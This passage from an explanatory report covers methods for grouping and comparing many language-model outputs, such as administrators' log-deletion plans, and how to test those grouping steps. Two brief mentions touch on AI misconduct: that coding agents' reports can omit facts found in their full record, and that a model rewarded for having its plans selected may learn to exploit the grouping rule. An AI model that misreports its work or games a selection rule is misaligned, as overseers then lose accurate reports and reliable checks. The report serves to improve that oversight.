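Trivedi, Upadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *A Hybrid Supervised-LLM Pipeline for Actionable Suggestion Mining in Unstructured Customer Reviews*, built a system in which a model extracts suggestions from reviews, rewrites them in a standard form, gives each one a category, and groups suggestions only within a category. The model chose the right category for 90% of 150 test items. Agreement with reference groups was 0.67, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Without the categories, agreement fell by 0.12. In early trials, grouping by embeddings had either split paraphrases or merged distinct issues, but the paper gives no figures for those trials.

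That system gives low priority to suggestions that fit no group, because a business cares most about requests that many customers make. The same rule would put the only plan that includes a backup at the bottom of the administrator's list.

The most direct evidence that comparing attributes reveals differences embeddings miss comes from fiction. *GENIE* compares stories through their answers to questions. For each of 100 stories, it had a model make three edits to each of six features and write three paraphrases. It measured how much each change altered the story's distance from about 3,400 others. The table gives the effect in standard deviations. The last column uses the classifier that NoveltyBench trained to detect whether readers would judge two texts equivalent.

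| Change to the story | *GENIE* | Cosine distance | NoveltyBench classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| New plot | 0.71 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| New setting | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.44 |
| New style | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.07 |
| Paraphrase only | 0.03 | 0.45 | 0.69 |

Paraphrasing changed cosine distance more than changing the plot did, though the paraphrase effect was negligible by the paper's statistical test. The NoveltyBench classifier's output also changed more with paraphrasing than with any of the three edits, perhaps because its developers trained it on shorter texts. The results support comparing outputs by attribute, but people judged that edits to the plot often changed other features too. Nobody has repeated the test on plans.

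The form's main weakness is that it omits any attribute nobody listed. Suppose two plans back up the logs, but one copies them to a drive that every employee can read. Both forms list the logs as recoverable and the plan as using a second drive, so the program merges the plans, even if the logs contain private data. A model could propose attributes for each request, as *GENIE* does for stories, and a final field for "anything else that could go wrong" would catch some omissions.

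A plan may also omit the relevant fact. In "Delete the old logs, which the nightly backup already covers", the deletion sounds recoverable, but the backup may not include that folder. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026) finds a related gap in coding agents' reports, which can omit facts that the full record contains. A program should therefore read a plan's commands as well as its summary, and should never count "unknown" as a match, even with another "unknown".

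A form with too few fields separates only the outputs that are easy to tell apart. Xin and Abouelseoud tested a rule that let the verifier compare two questions only if they shared a main verb. "Convert audio to video" and "convert video to audio" pass that test, as would plans A and B, which both delete the logs. On chatbot requests, the verifier's AUROC was 0.86 without the rule and 0.77 among pairs that passed it. The drop shows that the hard cases remained. It doesn't show that the final decisions got worse, because some drop is inevitable once a rule has removed the easy cases.

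### Showing the variation inside a group

A program can also reduce the harm from a merge error by showing what it merged. For the administrator's pool of 20 plans, the entry for the largest group could read "Delete the old logs (15 plans, of which 9 copy them to backup first)". From this one line, the administrator learns that a backup is possible, even if the designer didn't list backups as an attribute.

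To write that line, the program has to find which sentences correspond across the plans. Gero, Swoopes and colleagues (2024), in *Supporting Sensemaking of Large Language Model Outputs at Scale*, introduced a method for this called Positional Diction Clustering:

1. Split every output into sentences, and put each sentence in its own group.
2. Score each pair of sentences by the words they share, adjusted for their length.
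3. Go through the pairs from most to least similar. Merge two sentences' groups if the sentences are similar enough, occur at similar points in their outputs, and would form a group in which at least 70% of the sentences come from different outputs.
4. Leave any sentence without a counterpart as a group of one.

One display puts the outputs side by side and gives corresponding sentences the same colour. Another lists corresponding sentences under one another and greys out words repeated from the line above. If only one plan included a backup step, that step would have no colour in the first display and would stand alone in the second. One participant worked out without being told that uncoloured sentences were unique.

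Gero and colleagues tested these displays, along with simpler ones that highlight repeated phrases or unusual words, on 24 graduate students, who each also used a plain list for comparison. When students worked with nine versions of an email, the displays made no significant difference to their satisfaction with the final email or the time they took. When they compared 50 answers, 25 each from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, they found significantly more differences between the two models with the displays than with the list. They also worked longer, 9.7 minutes instead of 8.8, so the displays may have helped partly by keeping them interested.

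In eight case studies, people examined up to 100 outputs at a time from their own tasks. A journalist found that a prompt failed in one of 50 outputs, and that failure would have broken the web application the prompt was meant for. A participant working on trademarks compared the adjectives in otherwise similar sentences, because one adjective can decide whether two trademarks are confusingly similar. Most grouping programs would hide both differences.

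The program found no corresponding sentences when outputs varied too much, and it coloured almost everything when they varied little. The merging rule is a form of single linkage, and some groups grew so large that it wasn't clear why two sentences in the same group belonged together. Several people found it overwhelming to see many outputs at once, and the participant working on trademarks didn't want to see more than 20. She also needed to see sentences in context, which the interleaved list removes.

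None of the tasks involved spotting a dangerous step in a plan, so the study is only indirect evidence for that use. The study suggests that highlighting differences is worth the effort for dozens of outputs but unnecessary for nine short ones. For a large pool, a program could group the outputs first and show this kind of display when the reader opens a group.

### Testing a grouping step before relying on it

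A designer can test any of these methods with pairs of texts whose correct grouping is known. The pairs should have the same word overlap whether or not their meaning differs. For example, in the plan "Back up the old logs, then delete them", replacing "delete" with "remove" keeps the meaning, while replacing "old" with "new" changes it. In both cases, the original and the edited version share seven of their nine distinct words, an overlap of 0.78, so a program that responds only to the amount of rewording can't distinguish the two pairs. The test also needs heavily reworded pairs, some with the same meaning and some with different meanings.

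If a model writes the edits, someone has to check that each edit makes only the intended change. A second person who hasn't seen the program or the first set should then write another set, because Frias's most promising repair worked on one set and fell to near chance on the next. People should label the pairs without seeing the program's verdicts, and at least two should label some of the same pairs to show how often the right answer is unclear.

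The designer should also choose the threshold on one set of pairs and report results on another. In Xin and Abouelseoud's study, the fine-tuned verifier's best gain on searches was 4.5 points when they picked the threshold after seeing the results and 2.3 points when they set it using earlier requests.

An evaluation should count merge errors and split errors separately for each type of difference, because an overall figure can hide a serious weakness on one type.

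| Type of difference | Different plans merged | Equivalent plans split |
|---|---|---|
| Backup missing | 14 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Quantity changed | 1 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Steps in another order | 1 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Instruction negated | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

The program is right about 140 of 160 pairs (87.5%), but it merges most of the pairs in which one plan lacks a backup, so it is unsuitable for an administrator who needs old logs.

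A program that makes no errors on n independent pairs could still have a true error rate as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/n) at the 95% confidence level. This upper limit is 26% for 10 pairs, 4.9% for 60 and 1% for 300. The row for negated instructions has 20 pairs of each kind, so it is consistent with a merge error rate of up to 14%.

Testing pairs of outputs can't show how errors combine in a whole pool, so the designer should also plant known options. For instance, the designer could put one plan that includes a backup in a pool with 19 that don't, run the entire pipeline, and check whether the backup appears anywhere in what the reader sees. Repeating this with different requests, wordings and positions in the pool shows what share of planted options survive. A model rewarded for having its plans selected may learn to exploit the grouping rule, so the designer should repeat the tests after any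 such training.
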